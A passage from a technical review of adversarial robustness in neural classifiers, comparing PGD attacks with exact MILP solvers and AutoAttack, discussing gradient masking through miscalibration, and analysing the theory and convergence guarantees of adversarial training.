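These constraints force $h = 0$ when $a = 0$ and $h = z$ when $a = 1$. They are all linear except that $a$ must be an integer, so this is a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist.

Such a solver first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem an ordinary linear program but allows outputs that no real unit could produce, so the answer is only an upper bound on the lead. In the example, the bound is 0.35, reached at $\delta = 0.5$, where the true lead is −0.1. A positive bound does not rule out an error, so the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with $h_1$ active and one with it inactive.

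If $\delta \ge 0$, the third unit is always inactive and the bound falls to −0.1, so the solver can discard this half. If $\delta \le 0$, only the third unit can be active, and the bound is 0.2 at $\delta = -1$. Running the network there confirms a lead of 0.2, so the solver has found the adversarial example after one split. If both bounds had been negative, it would have proved that none exists. This procedure is called branch and bound. *Reluplex* also splits on units, but it first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs units whose outputs don't match their inputs, and splits only on a unit that keeps needing repairs.

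In the worst case, the solver has to split on every undetermined unit. In an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues studied, an average of only 121 were undetermined at a budget of 0.1. That still leaves more than $10^{36}$ combinations, yet for the median image the solver didn't have to split at all. Tight ranges were essential, since replacing the lower and upper limits with a single symmetric limit raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

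### PGD against the exact answer

Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and their solver on networks trained in several ways. Most of the networks came from certified training, which lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of training on attacks. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. A range means the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Network | ReLUs | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
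|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained with PGD | 400 | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Same design, trained for 0.2 | 4,804 | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Same design, trained for 0.3 | 4,804 | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Same design, trained for 0.4 | 4,804 | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |
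| MNIST, larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 0.3 | 88.84% | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, certified training | 6,244 | 2/255 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 107,496 | 8/255 | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% |

These gaps understate how often PGD fails, because most test images either have no adversarial example within the budget or are already misclassified. At a budget of 0.4, 22.85% of the test images were classified correctly but vulnerable to attack. PGD missed adversarial examples for 9.76% of the test images, or about 43% of the vulnerable ones. At a budget of 0.1, it missed 11% of the vulnerable images for the convolutional network and 12% for the network trained with PGD.

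Using one random start per image, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD almost always succeeds when the closest adversarial example is near the original image, but succeeds much less often when the closest one is almost at the limit of the budget. In the second case, only a small part of the allowed set contains errors, so few starting points lead to one. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose closest adversarial examples all lie just inside the budget. More restarts would probably have found some of the missed examples.

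There is little evidence on networks trained with PGD. Besides the small one in the table, Tjeng and colleagues tested a convolutional network trained with PGD. Its true robust accuracy was between 92.79% and 95.79%, while its accuracy against PGD was 95.90%, so the gap could be anywhere from 0.11 to 3.11 percentage points. The problem was hard to solve because an average of 546 units were undetermined, compared with 121 for the certified network of the same design.

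In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden units on MNIST, took ten images, and looked for the smallest per-pixel change that would turn each into each of the nine other digits. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients as PGD does, and then used the *Reluplex* solver to find the true minimum. Where the solver finished, the attack's perturbations were on average within 12% of the minimum, both for an ordinary network and for one trained with PGD. Carlini and colleagues regard this as support for the hypothesis that gradient attacks come close to the worst case.

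An error of 12% in distance affects robust accuracy only near the edge of the budget. If the budget is 0.2, an attack that is off by 12% misses only images whose closest adversarial example lies between about 0.18 and 0.2, which fits the pattern that Tjeng and colleagues found. But 12% is an average, and in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because the gradient initially led away from it. Random steps before the search didn't help much, whereas a small step towards the true minimum was enough for the search to reach it, so random restarts may not help PGD on these images either. PGD may also do worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which usually found smaller perturbations in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018).

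The same comparison gives a rare proof that adversarial training works. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, the closest adversarial example was on average 0.039 away for the ordinary network and 0.165 away, or 4.2 times as far, for the network trained with PGD. No future attack can find closer adversarial examples in these cases, though they come from only ten images.

### Steps, restarts and the loss

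Networks with tens of millions of parameters are too large for exact solvers, so researchers have to judge PGD by whether a better search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. PGD can fail because of its step size, its starting point or the loss it maximizes.

The step size is a problem because sign steps don't shrink near a maximum. In the toy network, PGD with steps of 0.1 from 0.25 goes to 0.35, then alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 forever. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) explain that a sign step is an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel's step size is divided by the size of its own current gradient, so a weak gradient produces as large a step as a strong one. They note that this can fail to converge even on convex problems.

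Once PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same cycle, and further steps are useless. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to detect the cycle and stop. On several ImageNet networks, stopping early often cut the number of steps by a factor of ten without weakening the attack. When PGD could fool a network on an image, it often did so in fewer than ten steps. Long runs from a single start are therefore a poor use of computing time, and a good result after hundreds of steps is only slightly more informative than one after twenty.

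Changing the loss can help more than adding restarts. Robey and colleagues constructed cases where the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy doesn't cause an error, and *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from CIFAR-10. PGD found a perturbation of one image with a cross-entropy of 1.196, but the right class stayed ahead, with a probability of 30% against 20% for its nearest rival. A different attack reached a cross-entropy of 1.057 and put a wrong class ahead by 57% to 35%. On 190 test images, PGD failed to fool an 18-layer adversarially trained network, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises the lead of a wrong class, succeeded. Liu and colleagues put the frequency of such cases at 1.5% to 3%.

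On a 34-layer network, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both succeeded on the same 54.71% of test images, including those the network got wrong without an attack. PGD alone succeeded on another 1.84%, and Carlini–Wagner alone on another 1.57%, so together they would reach 58.12%. An improved version of PGD with ten restarts reached only 57.28%, using about as many steps as either attack alone.

### AutoAttack and its successors

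AutoAttack combines attacks that fail in different ways. Its improved PGD, called Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size according to its progress and uses momentum. AutoAttack runs it with cross-entropy and with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$-\,\frac{f_y - \max_{j\ne y} f_j}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}.$$

Here $f_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead. The denominator removes the effect of scale, so multiplying all the scores by ten, which doesn't change the predicted class, doesn't change the loss either. With cross-entropy, the same multiplication can push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero.

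The other two attacks are the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer by repeatedly approximating the decision boundary as flat, and the Square attack, which uses random search and needs no gradient. The Square attack is weaker than Auto-PGD on most networks, but it can succeed where gradients are useless. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. The settings are fixed, so someone who proposes a new defence can't make it look more robust by choosing a poor step size for the attacks.

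Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 and ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Liang and colleagues ran two of its attacks well past the default iteration limit on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. The best result often came after the default limit, and some runs were still improving when they reached the new limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations.

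Liu and colleagues ran PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, Auto-PGD and their own attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), on CIFAR-10 networks trained in four ways. SDM first lowers the probability of the right class, then suppresses the other strong classes one at a time so that a single wrong class can become the most probable. Each attack took 500 steps per image, which Auto-PGD divided among ten starts. The table gives the robust accuracy of a 34-layer network under each attack at a budget of 8/255. HAT, LOAT and MART are variants of adversarial training.

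| Training method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with PGD | 43.45% | 43.72% | 42.72% | 41.21% |
| MART | 51.53% | 46.30% | 50.63% | 45.57% |
| HAT | 53.09% | 49.37% | 52.34% | 47.08% |
| LOAT | 54.90% | 50.72% | 54.04% | 48.96% |

PGD overestimates robust accuracy by about two points after standard training and by about six after each of the variants. MART scores eight points higher than standard training under PGD but only about four points higher under SDM, so almost half of its apparent advantage came from PGD's failure to find stronger attacks.

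SDM's designers produced these results and chose its settings after extensive experiments. They describe its strength as comparable to the full AutoAttack, so it doesn't show that AutoAttack's figures are far off. In their own results, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead of SDM on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards, which contradicts their claim that SDM is the strongest single attack at every budget. At those budgets, though, nearly every image can be attacked successfully.

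### Gradient masking

PGD's error is largest when gradient masking misleads the search. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) isolates one way this happens. Its experiment uses text classifiers, where the attacker replaces words or characters, but the comparison is unusually clean because the original and altered models give identical answers.

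A classifier turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Dividing the scores by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before this step changes how confident the model is but not which class comes first. Suppose there are two classes and the right one's score is 4 higher, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. If changing a word cuts the lead to 3, the probability falls to 95.3%, so the attacker can see that the change helped. With $T = 0.1$, the leads become 40 and 30, and the probability falls short of 1 by about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ before the change and $9 \times 10^{-14}$ after it. In 32-bit arithmetic, both probabilities round to exactly 1, so the attacker sees no difference and has nothing to guide the next change.

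Raina and colleagues applied this to a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They changed only its temperature, not its weights, then ran four standard text attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Same model, very overconfident | 88.96% | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
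| Same model, very underconfident | 88.96% | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Trained with PGD | 88.24% | 33.65% | 19.92% | 26.70% | 26.05% |
| Trained with PGD and normalised gradients | 88.59% | 39.94% | 58.02% | 64.45% | 67.02% |

The overconfident model appears up to three times as robust as the original, although the same texts would fool both. The last row shows that this can also happen by accident. One published method normalises the gradients during training, and this step made models almost 100% confident and produced the same apparent gain. Raina and colleagues report that most of this gain disappeared once they corrected the confidence before attacking, and they recommend doing so in every robustness test.

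PGD on images should be less sensitive to temperature, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. With two classes, dividing the scores by $T$ multiplies the gradient of the cross-entropy by a positive number, so its sign doesn't change. The attack fails only when rounding removes part or all of the gradient, which becomes possible once the right class's score leads the other by more than about 17. A loss based on this lead avoids the problem, which is one reason to include such a loss when testing a model.

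Gowal and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with three different losses for the attacker, including the lead, and always used cross-entropy for the defender. They then tested each model with a 40-step PGD attack on the lead and with their stronger set of attacks.

| Attacker's loss in training | Accuracy under 40-step PGD | Accuracy under stronger attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
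| Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| Change in the output probabilities | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |
| Lead of a wrong class | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |

Training against the lead gave the best result under PGD, but under the stronger attacks it was two points worse than cross-entropy, and more than three points worse with 500,000 additional photographs. Gowal and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking. The result is a problem for Robey and colleagues' argument that the attacker should always maximise the lead, although their method searches separately for each wrong class and so uses many more gradient steps. A plausible explanation is that the lead is the right objective for the attacker, but a short search for it is easier to mislead.

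### Stronger attacks during training

If PGD misses some attacks, a better attack during training might yield a more robust model. A longer search doesn't seem to be enough, because Gowal and colleagues found no significant gain from more than 10 steps. This fits the findings that successful attacks usually need fewer than 10 steps, and that PGD misses attacks because it starts in the wrong place or maximizes the wrong loss, which extra steps don't fix.

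Gowal and colleagues also strengthened the attacker by giving it a larger budget in training than in testing. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 8.8/255 increased robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.65%, and a budget of 9.6/255 gave 51.81%. With the additional photographs, the same two increases in budget raised robust accuracy from 58.41% to 58.72% and 58.77%. The baseline figures varied by about 0.25 points between training runs, so the one-point gain without the photographs is probably real, but the gain with them may be mostly noise.

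Robey and colleagues' models became more robust as the search grew longer, but lost some clean accuracy. The benefit of extra search also seems to depend on the budget, since in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues two PGD steps beat one sign step only at the larger budget. This is consistent with the exact results on MNIST, where PGD missed far more at larger budgets.

A direct test would train one network against PGD and another against an exact solver, but the exact solver is too slow. On the convolutional MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues trained with PGD, the solver took an average of 136 seconds per image, even with a 20-minute limit per image. At that rate, a single pass through the 60,000 training images would take about 94 days on their eight-processor machine, and training needs many passes.

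## Whether training on approximate worst cases provably lowers the adversarial loss

A PGD attack that misses some adversarial examples can still be good enough for training if updating the model on the perturbations it finds lowers the true adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues' proof of this for a single update with a perfect attack contains a mistake. When an example has several equally bad perturbations, the update can raise the adversarial loss. This has had little effect in practice, probably because later updates make up for the increase. An attack that keeps missing the worst perturbation is a more serious problem. The theorems about whole training runs avoid it by assuming a nearly exact attack, by covering only the loss under the training attack, or by restricting the data.

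### Danskin's theorem

Take one training example and let

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

be its worst loss, so that the adversarial loss $\rho$ is the average of $\varphi$ over the data. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, describes how $\varphi$ changes when the parameters start to move in a direction $d$. Let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If $S$ is closed and bounded, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ exists and varies continuously, the rate of change is

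$$D_d\,\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta^* \in S^*(\theta)} \ d \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the loss at each changes at its own rate as the parameters move, and the maximum initially changes at the rate of whichever rises fastest or falls slowest. An update therefore lowers the maximum only if it lowers the loss at all of them. Perturbations with a slightly lower loss don't affect this initial rate, but they can become the worst ones once the parameters have moved far enough.

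If there is only one worst perturbation, the formula reduces to $\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$. The defender can then treat the perturbed input as fixed, as the usual training loop does, and still follow the exact gradient. Researchers often state this equality without requiring the worst perturbation to be unique. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, states it for any maximisation problem. The paper adds that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD, which doesn't solve the attacker's problem exactly, but that training with PGD still works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

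Mądry and colleagues claimed as a corollary that if the gradient $g$ at any worst perturbation isn't zero, a small step along $-g$ lowers $\varphi$, even when several perturbations tie for worst. Danskin's theorem does imply that a small step along $g$ raises $\varphi$, because the maximum in the formula is at least $g \cdot g$. If $\varphi$ had no kinks, a small step along $-g$ would then lower it. But $\varphi$ can have a kink where perturbations tie, and at a kink it can rise in both directions.

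### Updates that raise the loss

Latorre et al. (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, found the error and gave a counterexample in which the loss rises at any learning rate. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) gives a simpler one. The loss is $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every perturbation gives the same loss, so each is a worst case. If the attacker returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, so the update moves $\theta$ below zero and the worst-case loss rises.

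The same thing happens in the one-feature game at its equilibrium weight of 0. A gradient step on the perturbation from the closed form makes the weight positive, which raises the worst-case loss.

In both cases the model was already at the minimum, so no update could have helped. The corollary can also fail where a better update exists. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two perturbations of an example, A and B, both give the highest loss. Let the gradient be $(1, 0)$ at A and $(-2, 1)$ at B. The table gives the change in each loss per unit of step size, for a small step.

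| Step | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient, $(-1, 0)$ | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Against B's gradient, $(2, -1)$ | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| Against their average, $(0.5, -0.5)$ | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| $(-0.1, -0.3)$ | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A step against either gradient raises the worst loss, and so does a step against their average. Running the attack from several starts and averaging the gradients therefore does not solve the problem. Only the step in the last row lowers both losses.

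### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a way to find such a step, which they call Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The defender finds $M$ strong perturbations instead of one, computes the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$, and looks for the weighted average with the shortest length:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \Big\|\sum_m \alpha_m g_m\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1.$$

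The update steps in the direction opposite to this average. In the example, weights $\alpha$ on A and $1-\alpha$ on B give the vector $(3\alpha - 2,\ 1-\alpha)$, which is shortest at $\alpha = 0.7$. The average is then $(0.1, 0.3)$, and a step in the opposite direction gives the last row of the table.

Let $g^*$ be the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Every gradient must satisfy $g_m \cdot g^* \ge \|g^*\|^2$, because otherwise shifting a little weight towards $g_m$ would make the average shorter. A step against $g^*$ therefore lowers the loss at all $M$ perturbations. If $g^*$ is zero, no direction lowers all of them and the model should not change. In the one-feature game at weight 0, the gradients range from −0.03 to 0.01 depending on the attacker's shift. A mixture of them equals zero, so DDi would correctly leave the weight unchanged.

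The guarantee holds only for the perturbations that the defender has found, and there may be infinitely many worst perturbations. Raina and colleagues' formula for a batch uses a further shortcut. It averages the gradients over the batch for the first perturbation of every image, then for the second, and so on, and applies one set of weights to these $M$ averages. With 10 perturbations for each of 128 images, there are $10^{128}$ ways to choose one per image, and the formula mixes only 10 of them.

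DDi also rescales the combined gradient to length 1. Raina and colleagues, who adapted DDi to text classifiers, found that normalised gradients can make a model look more robust than it is. This is a reason to test DDi with other attacks as well as PGD.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. These results are for the kind of network the theory covers, with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside a network using the averages of each batch). PGD training still did better on the networks people usually train, which have ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. DDi also needs several attacks per image, while the usual loop needs one.

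### Why ties do little harm

If the loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters change, $\varphi$ has an ordinary gradient at almost every $\theta$, so exact ties should be rare. Near-ties seem common, however. In a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher showed that perturbations found from different starting points stay well apart and have similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found earlier. A near-tie can make an update of ordinary size raise the adversarial loss. If the loss is 1.00 at A and 0.99 at B, a step of size 0.1 against A's gradient could lower the loss at A to 0.90 but raise it at B to 1.19.

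Even so, Cevher tells students that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter". Continuing the example suggests why. Training starts from a tie and takes small steps of size $\eta$, and an exact attacker returns the worse of A and B before each step.

| Step | Attack | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $-\eta$ | $+2\eta$ | $+2\eta$ |
| 2 | B | $+\eta$ | $-3\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
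| 3 | A | 0 | $-\eta$ | 0 |
| 4 | A | $-\eta$ | $+\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| 5 | B | $+\eta$ | $-4\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| 6 | A | 0 | $-2\eta$ | 0 |
| 7 | A | $-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | B | $+\eta$ | $-5\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| 9 | A | 0 | $-3\eta$ | 0 |
| 10 | A | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ |

Losses are shown as changes from their starting values. The worst loss rises at first, but after ten steps both losses have fallen by $\eta$. The attacker chose A seven times and B three times, matching DDi's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the ten updates sum to ten steps of $(-0.1, -0.3)$. Ordinary training with small steps thus moves in DDi's direction on average, without extra attacks, although the loss fluctuates.

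### Attacks that miss the worst perturbation

This correction works only because the attacker switches to B when B becomes worse. If the search always ends at A, ten updates against A's gradient lower the measured loss by $10\eta$ while the true worst loss rises by $20\eta$, and the training loop doesn't detect the increase. A tie wastes a few steps, but an attack that keeps missing the same perturbation can make the model steadily less robust.

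Liang and colleagues warn that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the defender's update misleading, and discuss a case in which the update is zero. This can happen with the loss $\theta^2\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is $\theta^2$, at either end of the range. A gradient-based attack that starts at $\delta = 0$ stays there because the gradient in $\delta$ is zero. The gradient in $\theta$, $2\theta\delta^2$, is then also zero, so a model at $\theta = 1$ would stop learning with a measured loss of 0 and a true worst-case loss of 1.

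A random start fixes this example, because gradient ascent from any other point moves towards one of the ends. A random start helps less where the loss is flat over a whole region, which can happen in ReLU networks.

### Guarantees for a whole run

Proving convergence over the whole run requires a bound on how abruptly the gradient of $\rho$ can change. Such a bound is easiest to prove when the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it curves downwards at a rate of at least some $\mu > 0$ along every line. There is then exactly one worst perturbation, and it moves smoothly as the model changes.

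Adding a curvature term to Cevher's example shows the effect. Let the loss be $\theta\delta - \mu\delta^2/2$, still with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is $\theta/\mu$, or the nearest end of the range if $\theta/\mu$ lies outside it, and the worst loss is

$$\varphi(\theta) = \begin{cases} \theta^2/(2\mu) & \text{if } |\theta| \le \mu, \\ |\theta| - \mu/2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

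The curvature smooths the kink at zero, so the gradient at the worst perturbation is always the true gradient of $\varphi$. As $\mu$ shrinks, the smoothed region narrows and the kink returns.

Strong concavity also limits the harm from an imperfect attack. Suppose that the attack always comes within $\tau$ of the highest loss. The perturbation it returns is then at most $\sqrt{2\tau/\mu}$ away from the worst one. If $\nabla_\theta L$ changes at a rate of at most $C$ as the perturbation moves, the defender's gradient is off by at most $C\sqrt{2\tau/\mu}$. Let $K$ limit how fast the gradient of $\rho$ changes. If the defender uses the whole dataset at each of $T$ updates, with learning rate $1/K$, then

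$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla\rho(\theta_t)\|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2K\big(\rho(\theta_0) - \min\rho\big)}{T} + \frac{2C^2\tau}{\mu}.$$

More updates shrink the first term but not the second, so training reaches models where $\rho$ is nearly flat, and how flat depends on the attack. In the example with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the gradient error is at most 0.2. Near $\theta = 0$, the true slope is $2\theta$, so the update points the right way whenever $\theta$ is more than 0.1 from its best value. Computing the gradient on random batches adds a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

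Under strong concavity, if the loss is also smooth, each step of plain gradient ascent with a suitable step size also removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so a few extra steps make $\tau$ much smaller.

Neural networks badly violate the theorem's assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. In any region of inputs where no ReLU switches between active and inactive, a ReLU network's scores are linear in the input. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss is convex in the perturbation there. This fits the observation by Mądry and colleagues that the loss along the line between two maxima is convex and highest at the ends, whereas a strongly concave function can't have two maxima.

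Experiments on adversarially trained networks also show that the perturbation an attack finds can jump when the parameters change slightly. These jumps make the adversarial loss less smooth and slow down training, and larger perturbation budgets make the final minima sharper. The bound predicts this kind of loss of smoothness, since the gradient of $\rho$ has a Lipschitz constant $K = K_0 + C^2/\mu$, where $K_0$ bounds how fast $\nabla_\theta L$ changes with the parameters, and $K$ grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero.

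There is a guarantee that doesn't need concavity. Jin and colleagues prove it for any loss that is smooth in both the model and the perturbation. The attack must always come within $\tau$ of the highest loss. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $\ell$, they replace $\varphi$ by a smoothed version,

$$\tilde\varphi(\theta) = \min_{\theta'}\ \varphi(\theta') + \ell\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^2 ,$$

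which has no kinks. After $T$ small gradient steps on the perturbations that the attack returns, the expected squared slope of $\tilde\varphi$ is at most a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ plus $4\ell\tau$. A small slope of $\tilde\varphi$ means that $\theta$ is close to a point where $\varphi$ itself is almost stationary.

This result confirms what the ten-step example suggested, that ties don't prevent convergence. But it assumes that the attack finds nearly the highest loss at every step. Converging to a local maximum isn't enough, so for a neural network the assumption again requires the NP-hard search.

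The theorem also guarantees only a stationary point, which may be a poor model. The very small MNIST networks that gave every image the same class under PGD training may have been stuck at such a point. A theorem that guarantees a low adversarial loss has to use more of the structure of neural networks.

### Very wide networks

Ruiqi Gao and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training of very wide networks reaches a low loss under the attack used in training. Their argument comes from online learning, the study of how to make a series of decisions when the losses change from round to round. At update $t$, the attack turns the training set into a perturbed set. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model $\theta$ on that fixed set. If $\ell_t$ is convex in $\theta$, a standard bound for gradient descent compares the models in the run with any fixed model $\theta'$:

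$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta_t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta') + \frac{RG}{\sqrt T},$$

where $R$ is the distance from the starting point to $\theta'$, $G$ is a limit on the length of the gradients, and the learning rate is $R/(G\sqrt T)$. No allowed perturbation can push the loss of $\theta'$ above its own worst case, so every term on the right is at most $\rho(\theta')$. With $R = 10$, $G = 1$ and 10,000 updates, the average loss under attack during training is therefore within 0.1 of the adversarial loss of the best model that lies within distance 10 of the start.

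The bound holds for any attack, however weak, because it covers only the loss under that attack. Training against a useless attack gives a low training loss but no robustness. If the attack always comes within $\tau$ of the highest loss, the average true adversarial loss exceeds the bound by at most $\tau$, however long training runs.

For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the worst-case attack has an exact formula and the loss is convex in the weights. Training with small gradient steps therefore provably approaches the lowest adversarial loss, whereas refitting the classifier completely after each attack can cycle.

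The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters, so Gao and colleagues analyze very wide networks, where many hidden units contribute to a change in the output and each has to move only a little. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units with 784 inputs each, and its weights start as random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each unit's weight vector then has a length of about 28. If the whole layer moves a distance of 1, a typical unit's weight vector moves by about 0.01. Over such a small move, the output is almost linear in the weights, so the loss is almost convex and the online-learning bound nearly holds.

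The bound is useful only if some model close to the initial one is robust. Gao and colleagues proved that such a model exists for a two-layer network, but their proof requires an unusual activation function and a width that grows exponentially with the number of input features, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. They also proved that the capacity needed to fit every example robustly grows with both the number of examples and the number of features, while the capacity needed for ordinary fitting grows only with the number of examples. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that small networks fail under PGD training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 32-layer networks with three and ten times the usual width reached a training accuracy close to 100%.

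In 2020, Yi Zhang, Orestis Plevrakis and colleagues removed the need for exponential width. Their theorem covers two-layer networks with ordinary ReLUs and requires only polynomial width. It assumes that the training examples are far enough apart that the attacker can't move two of them to the same point. This is reasonable because no classifier could be correct at a point shared by two classes. The main step of the proof shows that a ReLU network close to its random start can approximate a sharp step, so it can give one answer throughout the allowed set around an example and a different answer around its neighbour.

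Both theorems describe networks whose hidden units hardly change during training. Practical networks are much narrower than the theorems require, and their units change a great deal as they learn to detect edges, textures and shapes. The theorems also cover only the training loss, so they don't rule out robust overfitting.

### A proof that includes PGD

The theorems for wide networks don't explain how the attacker finds a near-optimal perturbation. Poorya Mianjy and Raman Arora deal with this for two-layer networks by changing the attacker's loss. For two classes, let $z$ be the margin on the perturbed input, which is positive when the answer is right. The usual attacker maximises $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and this loss is almost flat when the model is confidently right. At $z = 10$ its slope is about −0.00005, so plain gradient ascent barely moves. Mianjy and Arora's attacker maximises the reflected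 loss

$$-\log(1+e^{z}),$$

whose slope at $z = 10$ is almost exactly −1. Both losses fall as the margin grows, so they have the same worst perturbation, but the reflected loss gives the search a useful gradient when it most needs one. It is also never positive, so unlike cross-entropy it is a lower bound on the error count.

With this reflection, Mianjy and Arora prove how many PGD steps the attacker needs for a near-optimal perturbation and how many updates the defender needs for a robust network. The result holds for any network width and initialization, and it bounds the robust error on new data as well as on the training set. The reflection would not change an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, apart from rounding.

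The result assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes, which isn't true of photographs of different objects. Optimal adversarial training would already solve a linearly separable problem without a neural network or a search for perturbations. The theorem is still useful because it proves that adversarial training can succeed for a nonlinear model without extreme width, even when the attacker and the learner only approximate their best responses.

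### Games between two networks

Deep Patel and Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved in December 2025 that two-layer neural networks playing against each other, taking gradient steps in turn, converge with high probability to a Nash equilibrium if they are wide enough and start at suitable random values. The payoff must be convex in one network's output and concave in the other's, although it is neither convex nor concave in the networks' parameters.

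The proof rests on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out flat spots that aren't optimal. For a player who minimises $U$, the condition is

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla U\|^2 \ \ge\ \mu\,(U - \min U),$$

so the gradient can be zero only at the minimum. The maximising player satisfies the mirror image. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that wide networks satisfy both conditions near their random start, and that the whole path of training is short enough to stay there.

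The paper lists adversarial training among its motivating applications, but it doesn't fit the theorem well. The attacker could be a network that produces perturbations, but its output would then pass through the defender's network, so the payoff would not be concave in that output. With ReLUs and cross-entropy, the payoff would be convex within each linear region, whereas the theorem needs it to be concave for the maximising player. Adversarial training also looks for a min-max solution, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

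### Hardness results

Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis showed in 2021 how hard min-max problems can be without such structure. An approximate local min-max point is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing their own move slightly. When the payoff is smooth, such a point always exists for suitable settings of "small", but the three proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Researchers know of no efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems and consider one unlikely.

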